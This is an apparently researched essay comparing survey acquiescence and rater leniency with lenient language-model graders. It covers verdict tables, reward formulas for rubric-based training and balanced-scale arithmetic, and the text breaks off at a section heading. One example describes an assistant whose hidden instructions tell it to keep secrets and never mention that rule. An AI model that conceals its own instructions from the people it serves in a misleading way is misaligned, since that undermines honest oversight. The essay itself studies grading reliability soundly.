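# Acquiescence in surveys and leniency in human raters as models for lenient language-model graders

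## Questionnaires, essay raters and language-model graders

Acquiescence, or yea-saying, is a respondent's tendency to agree with the statements on a questionnaire regardless of their content. Leniency is a rater's tendency to give higher marks than a stated reference for the same work, and severity is the tendency to give lower ones. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and ratings, have dealt with acquiescence and leniency in people for decades. Developers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to grade answers written by other language models. These graders often accept answers that a careful human would reject, a tendency that looks similar to those seen in people.

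Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Autorubric* that education and psychology offer decades of work on scoring and on agreement between raters, and that nobody has yet applied it systematically to grading by language models. Acquiescence and leniency are different tendencies that arise in different settings. Before asking which of them a lenient model resembles, it helps to specify who responds to what in each setting and what would make a response correct.

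### A person answers statements about themselves

The agree-disagree question is one of the most common survey formats, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. The respondent reads a statement (an "item") and picks a point on a scale from disagreement to agreement. The Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item personality questionnaire, is typical. Its items complete the phrase "I am someone who..." with endings such as "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Tends to be disorganized", according to EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, an entry in an online catalogue of survey measures. In a 30-item short form that EMERGE also lists, the answers run from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"), with 3 as neutral.

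Psychologists use the items together to measure a latent trait, a quantity such as conscientiousness that nobody can observe directly and that makes some answers more likely than others. The short form has six items for each of five traits, and the scorer combines the answers into one score per trait. Agreement shows more of the trait on a forward-keyed item and less on a reverse-keyed one. For example, "Can be somewhat careless" is a reverse-keyed item on the conscientiousness scale, so the scorer flips the answer and counts a 5 as a 1. A scale with equal numbers of the two kinds is balanced, and *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* notes that every scale in the full inventory is balanced.

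Only the respondent can know the correct response to a questionnaire item such as "Tends to be disorganized". The instructions for a University of Vermont questionnaire include the sentence "There are no right or wrong answers", and respondents to items from IPIP, a public collection of personality items, are asked to describe themselves as they honestly see themselves. Because the respondent is also the person being measured, a researcher has no outside record to show that a particular "agree" is a mistake. The researcher has to look for acquiescence in the pattern of answers, for instance in someone who agrees with both a statement and its opposite.

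Some survey statements have a correct answer. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked respondents in the United States and China about rumours and political facts, including the false claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump. Knowing the correct answer is only of limited help, because the survey is meant to find out what people believe. Hill and Roberts give the example of a survey in which 30% answer "True" to the rumour that Barack Obama's health law created "death panels". All of them may believe the rumour, or some or all may have defaulted to "True" because they did not know.

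### A rater marks somebody else's essay

An essay rater marks another person's writing, usually after practice on essays that other raters have already marked. The mark is about the essay or the writer's ability, not about the rater.

Most raters work from a rubric, which lists the criteria for good work and often describes each level of performance. A rater using a holistic rubric gives one overall mark, while a rater using an analytic rubric scores each criterion separately. Separate scoring reduces the risk of halo, the influence of an overall impression on judgments of separate qualities. A criterion can have several levels, such as 1 to 5 for organisation, or it can be binary, meaning the work either meets it or does not. Binary criteria suit work with definite content. Rao and Callison-Burch use 1,240 student answers, each about 120 words long, to four college chemistry questions. Human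 graders had marked the answers against a total of 27 binary criteria.

There is no answer key for whether an essay is well organised. The usual substitute is the judgment of other qualified readers, which may come from a second rater, a panel of experts or the average of many marks. Leniency is always relative to some such reference, and the reference has errors of its own. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers independently applied binary criteria to answers written by language models. They agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82, which is good by the standards of the field. Because even good references contain some disagreement, a rater who departs from the reference on one essay may well be right, but departures in the same direction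 over hundreds of essays are harder to defend.

### A language model checks a criterion

A grader is a language model that judges an answer; many papers call it a "judge" or a "verifier". In the simplest arrangement, it receives the task, the answer and one criterion, and returns a verdict. Both the instructions and the method of obtaining the verdict can be simple. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which "met" means "The thing described in the criterion IS present in the submission" and "unmet" means that it is not. A third option covers insufficient evidence, with advice to use it rarely. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word and took the higher-scoring word as the verdict.

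*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a grader wrongly passed a response. A user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal such secrets and never to mention that rule. It refused, and cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was that the assistant avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The grader judged the criterion met because the assistant had kept the secret. The human verdict was that the assistant was right to refuse but failed the criterion because it had disclosed the instruction.

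Here the "yes" can reasonably be called an error, because anyone can check the criterion against the transcript. Peng and colleagues had two groups of people independently label 2,458 pairs of output and criterion. The groups agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. They had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. The correct response is therefore a human label, as it is for an essay, but the question is narrower and often factual.

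Like an essay rater, then, a grader judges work that does not describe the grader, but it does so as a survey respondent would, by reading a short sentence and saying yes or no to it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea of a latent trait too, and treats the pattern of verdicts on an answer much as a psychologist treats a person's answers to a set of items. The trait it infers is the quality of the answer rather than a property of the grader.

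### What the verdicts are for

Many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, report the share of answers or criteria that a grader accepts. The choice of grader can change that figure substantially. Rao and Callison-Burch had two graders check reports by OpenAI's research system against the same expert-written criteria. The first gave a score of 0.62 and the second 0.77. At most one of these scores can be right, and without human verdicts on the same reports, we cannot tell whether the second grader was lenient or the first severe.

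Verdicts also feed into training. In reinforcement learning a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward answers more likely in future. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, computed the reward from binary verdicts:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria that the grader marks as met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

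Gunjal and colleagues gave an "essential" criterion a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. If a rubric has one of each and an answer meets only the last two, the correct reward is 1.0 ÷ 2.0, or 0.5. One wrongful yes on the essential criterion doubles the reward to 1.0, and training then favours an answer that fails the most important criterion. Their real rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria, which reduces the effect of any single error but not of errors that all run in one direction. They also tried letting the grader read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked somewhat better overall. Rubric-based training has spread quickly, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) compares nineteen methods for text, software agents, images and audio.

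### A table of verdicts

Suppose a grader checks 100 answers against one criterion, and 70 meet it according to trusted human labels. The grader's verdict is yes for 67 of those 70 and for 15 of the other 30.

| | Grader says yes | Grader says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer meets the criterion | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| Answer does not meet it | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of answers that really meet the criterion, here 70%. The yes rate is the share to which the grader says yes, rightly or wrongly, here 82%. The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, looks only at the top row: 67 out of 70, or 96%. The true-negative rate, or specificity, looks only at the row below: 15 out of 30, or 50%. (The grader is also right in 82 cases out of 100, but that this equals the yes rate is an accident of the numbers.)

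This grader is lenient. It almost never rejects a good answer, but it accepts half of the bad ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this combination "agreeableness bias". The 82% yes rate alone does not show that the grader is lenient. Given a different set of 100 answers, 90 of which meet the criterion, another grader could say yes to 82 of those 90 and to none of the other ten. Its yes rate would also be 82%, but it would err only by being too severe, rejecting eight good answers.

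The same thing happens with real graders. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, the grader accepted 62% of a model's answers while human raters accepted 72%, so the grader was too strict. The graders in *CalibratedRubric* (2026) had similar yes rates, between 56% and 63%, but only 47% of the human labels were positive.

Comparing the yes rate with the base rate is clearly better than looking at the yes rate alone. It still falls short of a measure of the grader, because the gap depends on the mix of answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the relation:

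yes rate = true-positive rate × base rate + (1 − true-negative rate) × (1 − base rate)

For the invented grader this is 0.957 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.82, as expected. If the same grader marks a much weaker set of answers, with a base rate of 20%, its yes rate falls to 59%, but it overstates the share of good answers by 39 points instead of 12. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the base rate at which the error changes sign, which is about 92% for this grader. Above that, the good answers it rejects outnumber the bad ones it accepts, so at a base rate of 95% its yes rate is 93%, slightly too low.

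The true-positive and true-negative rates do not shift with the mix of good and bad answers, which is why Collot and colleagues prefer them for choosing a grader. This assumes that the bad answers are about as hard to recognise in one set as in another. A grader would presumably accept more bad answers from a set full of near misses than from a set full of nonsense.

This kind of leniency raises scores and also shrinks the differences between systems. The fraction of a true difference that remains in the scores is the share of good answers the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. For the invented grader, that fraction is 0.957 − 0.50, or about 0.46, so two systems whose true pass rates differ by 10 points will appear to differ by about 4.6.

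A yes rate that matches the human one also doesn't show that the grading is good. With a balanced set of worked examples in its prompt, the grader that Ahmad and colleagues tested accepted 55.5% of 200 answers about videos, against 56.5% for the human labels. But it was wrong on 82 of the 200. It wrongly accepted 40 answers and wrongly rejected 42, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the yes rate. When three of the four examples in the prompt carried the verdict "yes", it accepted 86% of the answers, 66 of them wrongly, and wrongly rejected 7. The change of examples sharply lowered the grader's threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it says yes. Its discrimination, which is how well it tells good answers from bad ones, was poor under both prompts.

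### Respondent, rater or neither

The table of verdicts is not enough to tell whether a lenient grader resembles a yea-saying respondent, a lenient rater, or neither. The 15 wrongful yeses could come from a bias toward the word "yes" regardless of the criterion, from a low standard for what counts as meeting a criterion, or from a failure with no close counterpart in either human literature, such as losing track of one relevant line in a transcript of tens of thousands of words.

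Researchers already describe language-model graders in terms used for people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) borrows its term from survey research, while other papers call judges lenient or strict, as an examination board might. The choice of term matters because acquiescence and leniency need different corrections. If the criterion about hidden instructions were reversed to ask whether the assistant *did* quote or paraphrase them, a grader with a habit of saying yes should say yes again, this time correctly. A grader that is merely generous to the assistant should now say no, missing the same fault again. Reversing half of the criteria in a rubric would therefore offset the first grader's errors but leave the second as lenient as before.

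## Acquiescence: agreeing regardless of content

Acquiescence is the part of a respondent's agreement that does not depend on their opinions. A high rate of agreement is not enough to establish it, because a respondent who agrees with nine statements out of ten may hold those nine opinions. Researchers can look for acquiescence by pairing statements with their opposites or by removing the statements. *Response tendency in a questionnaire without questions* reports that 197 Dutch psychology students, given a form with answer options but no items, preferred "yes", "true" and "satisfied" to "no", "false" and "dissatisfied", as Berg and Rapaport's subjects had in 1954. Item content cannot explain this preference, since there was none. The result does not show how much of the preference remains when people answer real questions.

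### Five respondents

Psychologists class acquiescence as a response style, a tendency to favour certain kinds of answer whatever the questions are about. *Response Styles in Survey Research*, by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, describes eight styles, including a habit of disagreeing and a preference for the middle of the scale. Answers to a questionnaire reflect these styles together with honest opinions, inattention and the wish to look good.

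The invented answers below show how far a researcher can separate them. Five people rate four statements from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). Two statements describe a sociable person and two an unsociable one, and each pair has one flattering and one unflattering statement.

| Statement | Anna | Ben | Carla | David | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I make friends easily (sociable, flattering) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
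| I talk too much (sociable, unflattering) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| I am happy in my own company (unsociable, flattering) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| I am awkward with strangers (unsociable, unflattering) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Anna agrees with the sociable statements and disagrees with the unsociable ones, so her agreement seems genuine. Ben agrees with all four, probably because of acquiescence, since it is odd for one person to make friends easily and also be awkward with strangers. Carla agrees with the flattering statements and disagrees with the rest, which is socially desirable responding.

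David answers in the same direction as Anna but uses only the ends of the scale. This may be extreme responding, which *Different Styles Different Times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) defines as a bias towards the highest and lowest categories. Or he may just be very sociable. A researcher would need his answers on unrelated topics to tell which.

If the questionnaire had contained only the first two statements, Anna, Ben, David and Emma would all have looked sociable. Van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016) point out in *Clusters of cultures* that when every item is worded in the same direction, a researcher cannot tell people who acquiesce from people who agree with the content.

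Emma may be a yea-sayer like Ben, or she may have ticked the same box four times without reading. Her case is difficult because both can produce identical answers. In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by the stage at which the respondent goes wrong. A careless respondent overlooks the content, while an acquiescent one takes it in and goes wrong later, when choosing an answer.

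Nieto and colleagues describe a third source of inconsistent answers, the difficulty of checking a statement against what one believes. An introvert can easily confirm "I am introverted" but has to work harder on "I am not extroverted", which is just as true. In their example, a ten-item scale has half its items reverse-keyed and scores that run from 10 to 40. A respondent whose true score is 14 gives wrong answers to half the items. Carelessness and difficulty in checking each raise the score to 25, and acquiescence raises it to 24, so readers can tell almost nothing about the cause from the total.

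Carla's habit also causes trouble because it can be mistaken for Ben's. A common index of acquiescence is how often people agree with both items in a pair of opposites. Vésteinsdóttir, Asgeirsdottir and colleagues, in *Item-pair measures of acquiescence*, tested it on 16 such pairs from the Big Five Inventory, which 849 Icelandic students had answered. The share who agreed with both items ranged from 4% to 52% across the pairs. Other students rated how desirable each characteristic was. People agreed with both items more often when the pair was more desirable, with a correlation of 0.75 for one group of raters and 0.66 for a second, smaller group. Much of what this index counts as acquiescence may therefore be people claiming two desirable qualities that are not quite opposites.

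### From true/false tests to the "response style myth"

The American educational psychologist Lee Cronbach studied acquiescence in the 1940s using true/false tests, which have an answer key. Students in doubt tend to answer "true". Suppose a test has 50 true statements and 50 false ones, and a student knows the answer to 30 of each. If she marks the other 40 statements "true", she gets all 50 true statements right but only 30 of the 50 false ones. The lenient grader in the table of verdicts shows the same pattern, with a high true-positive rate and a low true-negative rate. Her total is 80, the same as if she had marked all 40 doubtful statements "false". On a test with more true statements than false ones, though, her habit would earn her undeserved marks.

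Cronbach used the wider term "response set" for any tendency that leads a person to consistently answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. Messick (1966) recalls in *The Psychology of Acquiescence* that psychologists first thought of acquiescence as consistent differences between people in how likely they are to agree with items they are unsure how to answer.

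Researchers then extended the idea from examinations to questionnaires about attitudes and personality, where it cast doubt on some well-known findings. One was that people with less education scored higher on a scale of authoritarianism. Agreeing always counted as the authoritarian answer on that scale, and in *The American Voter* (1960), Campbell and colleagues argued that the difference arose only because less educated people agreed more with statements of any kind. Others began to treat acquiescence as a personality trait. In the same year, Couch and Keniston reported that yea-sayers were more impulsive and extraverted.

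Leonard Rorer attacked this whole line of work in 1965 in an article called "The great response style myth". According to *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), which defends the concept, the strongest objection from critics such as Rorer is that different measures of acquiescence often barely correlate. If the people who say yes too often on one questionnaire are not the people who do so on the next, there is no personal tendency to measure. But a whole population can still lean towards "yes" on average, as the students with the blank questionnaire did, without some people reliably leaning further than others. This average lean distorts estimates of how many people hold a view. Rorer's objection was aimed at differences between people, which distort individual scores and the correlations between scales.

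Later studies followed the same people over time. Wetzel, Ludtke and colleagues (2016), in *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years*, measured each style in a German panel study with items drawn at random from a large pool, so a shared topic is unlikely to have produced the agreement. They split the variance in each style on a single occasion into a part that was stable over the eight years and a part specific to that occasion. On average, the stable part accounted for 49% to 59% of the variance. Danner, Aichholzer and Rammstedt (2015), in *Acquiescence in personality questionnaires*, found moderate stability. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite further studies covering one year and four years, and judge that the evidence "might be enough" to counter Rorer.

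That cautious verdict seems right. Wetzel and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the view that differences in acquiescence are an illusion, but around half of the variance still depends on the occasion. The evidence for a link with personality is weaker, because most studies have measured personality with rating scales, and someone who agrees with everything will also agree that they are impulsive and outgoing.

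Even a modest response style can distort results. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas give an example from Baumgartner and Steenkamp, who found a correlation of 0.28 between people's concern for their health and their ethnocentrism, two attitudes with no obvious connection. When they controlled for response styles, the correlation fell to 0.02. *Acquiescent Response Tendency* concludes that any finding from a scale worded in one direction has at least two interpretations, and that researchers should take precautions whether or not they expect the bias to be large.

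### Why people agree

The explanation most familiar to survey researchers is that agreeing saves effort. The psychologist Jon Krosnick calls this "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for settling on an answer that is good enough. To answer carefully, a person has to understand the question, search their memory, form a judgment and translate it into one of the options. A bored or tired respondent may do all of this half-heartedly. People tend to look first for reasons in favour of an idea, and since most survey statements are at least reasonable, a short search usually turns up a reason to agree. A respondent who makes even less effort skips the search and the judgment and accepts the statement because that is easy to do and defend. Krosnick expects satisficing when the task is difficult and when the respondent's ability or motivation is low. Hard or ambiguous items should therefore get more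 agreement, especially from less able or less interested people.

Another explanation is that people agree out of deference, either to be polite or because they assume the researcher knows more than they do. If so, agreement should depend mainly on who is asking and how inferior the respondent feels to them. Difficulty would matter indirectly, since someone who is unsure has more reason to treat the statement as a hint. With an ambiguous item, respondents should lean towards whatever they think the questioner believes, which may mean disagreeing with the item.

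The last account starts from a theory proposed by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people cannot understand a statement without briefly accepting it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes more effort. Knowles and Condon applied this theory to questionnaires in a 1999 experiment that *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence* describes. Participants saw 50 pairs of opposite traits, such as "extroverted" and "introverted", and answered "It's me" or "It's not me" to each trait. A perfectly consistent person would give each answer 50 times. Participants chose "It's me" more often when the experimenters put extra demands on their attention. They were also much slower to answer "It's not me", as expected if a "no" requires an additional step.

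On the two-step account, people should also agree more with items that are hard to evaluate, because the second step fails more often. This should not extend to statements so obscure that the reader can make nothing of them, since there is then nothing to accept. Distraction should also affect conscientious people, whereas satisficing should largely disappear once people have a good reason to try.

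Deference alone does not explain the evidence well. Stricker (1962), in *Acquiescence and Social Desirability Response Sets, Item Characteristics, and Conformity*, found results mostly inconsistent with the idea that acquiescence is a form of conformity. In the studies that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review, telephone surveys produce more acquiescence than face-to-face ones, although an interviewer in the room presumably exerts more social pressure than one on the phone. Acquiescence also appears in online surveys with no interviewer. Interviewers can still increase it. Conrad, Davis and colleagues, in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, studied interviews in which researchers test draft survey questions by pressing people for detail about them. The worry is that people will go along with the interviewer and report problems they never had.

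The effort-saving explanation also has problems. In the surveys of rumours and political facts described earlier, Hill and Roberts paid some respondents for correct answers, and the bias persisted. Answering in a second language should take more effort and so increase acquiescence, but Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that it lowers acquiescence and increases use of the midpoint. Krosnick could fairly reply that choosing the midpoint also saves effort, but a theory that allows several shortcuts is hard to refute unless it specifies which one people will take. The slower "no" responses in Knowles and Condon's experiment don't settle the question either, because people who look first for reasons to agree would also take longer to disagree.

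The evidence on hard items is mixed. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the 32 statements in their pairs and found signs of difficulty with 14 of them, mostly words that someone did not understand. In the main sample, average agreement was 55% with those 14 statements and 54% with the rest. This counts against a simple link between difficulty and agreement. However, 12 interviews give only a rough measure of difficulty, and an awkward word does not stop people from knowing what they are like.

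Questions about remote facts, however, may increase acquiescence. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence in China than in the United States, and suggest that this may be because many of the rumours concerned American politics and were unfamiliar to Chinese respondents. Perhaps people agree more when they don't know the answer, but not when the wording alone is difficult. Cronbach's students, who marked "true" when in doubt, would fit that pattern.

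### How large the effect is

Saris (2005) counts more than one hundred studies, using many different methods, in which some respondents were inclined to agree with almost any assertion. Krosnick put the typical effect at about 10 percentage points. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. A gap of that size could arise if one person in ten agreed with everything and the rest answered consistently, but it could also arise if many people leaned slightly towards "agree".

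Krosnick also reports that answers to pairs of opposite statements had an average correlation of only −0.22 across more than 40 studies, whereas consistent answers should produce a strongly negative one. This is a less direct measure of acquiescence, since random errors also pull a correlation towards zero.

Hill and Roberts measured the gap with 53 questions in six surveys. For each question, they randomly showed respondents either the original claim or its negation. With one exception, more people endorsed the claim when endorsing it meant agreeing. For example, 64% endorsed the true claim that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election. Only 22% endorsed it when doing so meant rejecting its negation. The largest gap among the rumours was 43 points, for Chinese respondents asked whether Barack Obama was born abroad. The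 exception was a question about government planning of the September 11 attacks, where the gap was 12.5 points in the opposite direction.

Hill and Roberts found slightly more bias in the 35 questions with an unambiguous negation, in most cases made by adding or removing "not", than in the other questions. This suggests that the bias did not arise merely because the two versions of some questions were not exact opposites.

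They then use both versions to estimate what people believe:

share endorsing the original claim = belief + bias

share rejecting the negated claim = belief − bias

The average of the two shares is the estimate of belief, and half the gap between them is the bias. For the FBI question, these are 43% and 21 percentage points. The method assumes acquiescence is equally strong for both versions, an assumption Hill and Roberts acknowledge they have not tested.

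The bias also changed conclusions about who believes what. People are more inclined to believe false headlines that suit their politics. For the most widely reported fake stories, the link between politics and belief was 45% weaker when Hill and Roberts used the negated versions.

Their figures probably overstate acquiescence among attentive respondents. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated the American experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people on the original online platform and 3,036 from a panel known for better answers. The gap between the two versions, about 15 points in the original data, was 12 points on the same platform and 5 on the better panel. Some of what looked like acquiescence in the original survey was therefore probably inattention or fraud.

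### Education, age and country

Cruz and colleagues had begun with a puzzle about education. Hill and Roberts originally reported more acquiescence among less educated people, as *The American Voter* had. But the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, a code for "none of the above", and the analysis treated it as a real level of schooling. In the correction Hill and Roberts published in January 2025, the relationship was reversed, with the most educated respondents appearing to acquiesce most.

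Cruz and colleagues found the same odd result when they returned to the original platform, but on the better panel education made no difference. They conclude that some people on the original platform had lied about having postgraduate degrees and answered carelessly. One new question had two versions, which asked whether the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed or had denied credible reports of pets being eaten. On the original platform, the wording changed the result by nearly 25 points, but only among people who claimed a postgraduate education. On the better panel, the wording made no significant difference at any level of education. Among people on the original platform who passed all the attention tests, the relationship with education was weaker but still there.

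Outside this dispute, most studies find that acquiescence falls as education rises. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite research that found this almost everywhere in the world, along with studies that found more acquiescence among people with lower incomes and lower measured intelligence. A single null result from one American panel, with questions about political news, does not overturn that pattern, but it suggests that the relationship is weaker, or depends more on the topic, than the older literature implies. The evidence on age is less clear, since most of the studies in Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's review found more acquiescence among older people, while Hill and Roberts found more among the young.

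Acquiescence also varies by country. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues cite a comparison in which respondents in Spain, Italy and Greece acquiesced more than those in Germany, France and England. Two populations with identical views on the family can therefore have different average scores, and a researcher who ignores acquiescence may report this as a difference in values.

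## Reversed items and balanced scales

The standard precaution against this mistake is to word half of the statements on a scale so that they refer to the opposite pole of the attitude. Rensis Likert, after whom psychologists name the agree-disagree format, suggested this in 1932, according to Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*. Someone at one end of the attitude should then agree with half of the statements and disagree with the rest, while someone who agrees with everything will contradict themselves, and a simple model can quantify that contradiction.

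### The additive model

Suppose that each answer is the sum of an honest answer, a personal tendency to agree, and random error:

response = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

The midpoint of the scale is m, which is 3 on a five-point scale. The trait, θ (theta), is measured on the same scale, so it is the answer the person would give to a forward-keyed item if nothing interfered. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The tendency to agree, b, is positive for a yea-sayer and negative for someone who tends to disagree. It is not multiplied by k because acquiescence pushes the answer towards "agree" however the item is keyed.

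Over many items the random errors roughly cancel. That leaves two averages, the second taken before the scorer flips any answers:

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one from the other removes b, and adding them removes θ:

θ = m + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

b = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − m

Suppose a person has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.4 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference is 0.4, so the trait is 3.4. Half the sum is 3.8, so the bias is +0.8. The forward items alone would give a score of 4.2, and the reverse items alone, once flipped, would give 6 − 3.4 = 2.6. The gap between these one-sided scores is always twice the bias. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applies this relation to language models as well as people. Hill and Roberts used the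 same arithmetic on whole groups when they averaged the answers to a claim and its negation.

A scorer can get rid of b without estimating it. If a share r of the items is reverse-keyed, the average after flipping is:

score = θ + (1 − 2r)b

With no reverse-keyed items, the person in the example scores 4.2. If a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed, the score is 3.8, and if half are, the bias cancels and the score is 3.4. A few reversed items in a long questionnaire therefore reduce the bias but don't remove it. Even on a balanced scale, the bias cancels only in the total, and each single answer still contains b.

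The formulas give these results for the five invented respondents from the previous section:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | David | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mean (sociable statements) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Reverse mean (unsociable statements) | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Trait | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Bias | −0.25 | +1.25 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |

Ben now looks only slightly more sociable than average. Carla, who agreed with whatever was flattering, shows no bias, but only because each pair contained one flattering and one unflattering statement. If the sociable statements had all been flattering and the unsociable ones unflattering, her vanity would have raised her trait score.

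The balanced scale works less well for Emma. She ticked 4 every time, so her trait score is exactly 3, as it would be for anyone who gave the same answer throughout, yet she may be the most sociable of the five. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, object to balanced scales because they put yea-sayers at or near the middle without any reason to think they belong there. The additive model works for people whose opinions still show in how strongly they agree. If someone agrees equally with everything, a balanced scale prevents a falsely high score but can't recover their true score.

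### Trait variance and bias variance

Across a group of people, the forward and reverse means also show how much of the variation in answers comes from the trait and how much from bias. People high on the trait have high forward means and low reverse means, which pushes the correlation between the two towards −1. Yea-sayers have high values of both, which pushes it towards +1. In the additive model:

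covariance of forward and reverse means = variance of b − variance of θ

If there is no random error and the bias is unrelated to the trait, the correlation is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, divided by their sum. If the trait's variance is four times the bias's, the correlation is (1 − 4) ÷ (1 + 4), or −0.6. A correlation of zero means that the two variances are equal, and a positive one means that people differ more in their bias than in the trait.

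Random error complicates this reading, as it did for Krosnick's average of −0.22. The correlation also cannot reveal a bias that everyone shares. If b were 0.8 for every respondent, all the means would rise by 0.8 and the correlation would not change. To detect a shared bias, a researcher has to look at the level of the two means.

Some real scales do badly on this test. In *To reverse or to not reverse Likert-type items*, Vigil-Colet, Navarro-González and Morales-Vives (2020) gave each of 619 Spanish students one of two versions of an aggression questionnaire. In the version with both kinds of item, the forward and reverse halves of the indirect aggression scale should have agreed closely once the reverse items were flipped, but they correlated at only 0.155. The forward half correlated at 0.390 with the forward items for physical aggression, so the direction of the items mattered more than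 their subject in this case. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* reports that keying completely determined how 40 items about bad intellectual habits grouped together. The forward-keyed items correlated at 0.64 with conspiracist thinking and the reverse-keyed ones at 0.22, so a researcher with only forward-keyed items would have reported a much stronger relationship than one with only reverse-keyed items.

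Results like these have given reversed items a worse reputation than they deserve. Mayerl and Giehl (2018), in *A Closer Look at Attitude Scales with Positive and Negative Items*, point out that acquiescence strengthens the correlations between items worded in one direction and weakens them in a mixed scale. The usual measures of reliability depend on those correlations, so a one-directional scale can look more reliable because its items share a bias. Lower reliability in a mixed scale therefore does not by itself show that the reversed items did harm.

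### Opposites that are not mirror images

The model assumes that a reverse-keyed item is the exact opposite of a forward-keyed one. In practice, writers can reverse an item on a happiness scale by negating it with "not" or a similar word ("I am not happy"), or by replacing the key word with its antonym ("I am sad"), which makes it a polar opposite. Doing both produces a forward-keyed item, since agreeing with "I am not sad" counts towards happiness. "Negated" and "reverse-keyed" are therefore not synonyms, though researchers often treat them as such.

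Logicians distinguish contradictories from contraries. If two statements are contradictories, exactly one of them is true, as with "alive" and "dead". Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false, as with "tall" and "short". Adding "not" normally produces a contradictory, whereas an antonym is often only a contrary. Elek and colleagues adapt an example from Kam and colleagues, who considered how people of different heights would honestly answer:

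| Statement | Taller than average | Average height | Shorter than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am tall | agree | disagree | disagree |
| I am not tall | disagree | agree | agree |
| I am short | disagree | disagree | agree |
| I am not short | agree | agree | disagree |

The additive model assigns a response bias to a person of average height who answers honestly. Suppose "disagree" is scored 2 and "agree" is scored 4. This person disagrees with both "I am tall" and "I am short", so the formulas give a trait of 3 and a bias of −1, which would indicate a habitual nay-sayer. If the items are instead "I am not short" and "I am not tall", the same person agrees with both, and the bias becomes +1, which would indicate a yea-sayer.

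With "I am tall" and "I am not tall", the answers are 2 and 4, and the bias is correctly zero. But the trait score is now 2, the same as for a short person, because neither statement separates short people from average ones. Contraries are better for covering the whole range of a trait, which is another reason psychologists include reverse-keyed items, although contradictories are better for detecting acquiescence.

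Ordinary language also complicates reversing an item. Elek and colleagues note that people tend to take "I am not big" to mean "I am small" but do not take "I am not small" to mean "I am big". Someone who says "I am not very happy" could feel neutral or miserable. There are also fairly few antonym pairs that everybody regards as true opposites.

Kam and colleagues argue that respondents who fall in the middle of a trait and answer honestly are the main reason statistical analyses split one trait into two, one for the forward items and one for the reversed items. Elek and colleagues want researchers to rule out such explanations before blaming respondents, although they concede that nobody has yet directly tested most of their linguistic hypotheses. People of average height can seemingly reject both "tall" and "short" without contradicting themselves, but this doesn't explain why anyone would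 accept both. It also does little to explain the gaps that Hill and Roberts found even with unambiguous negations.

### Misreading, carelessness and the first item

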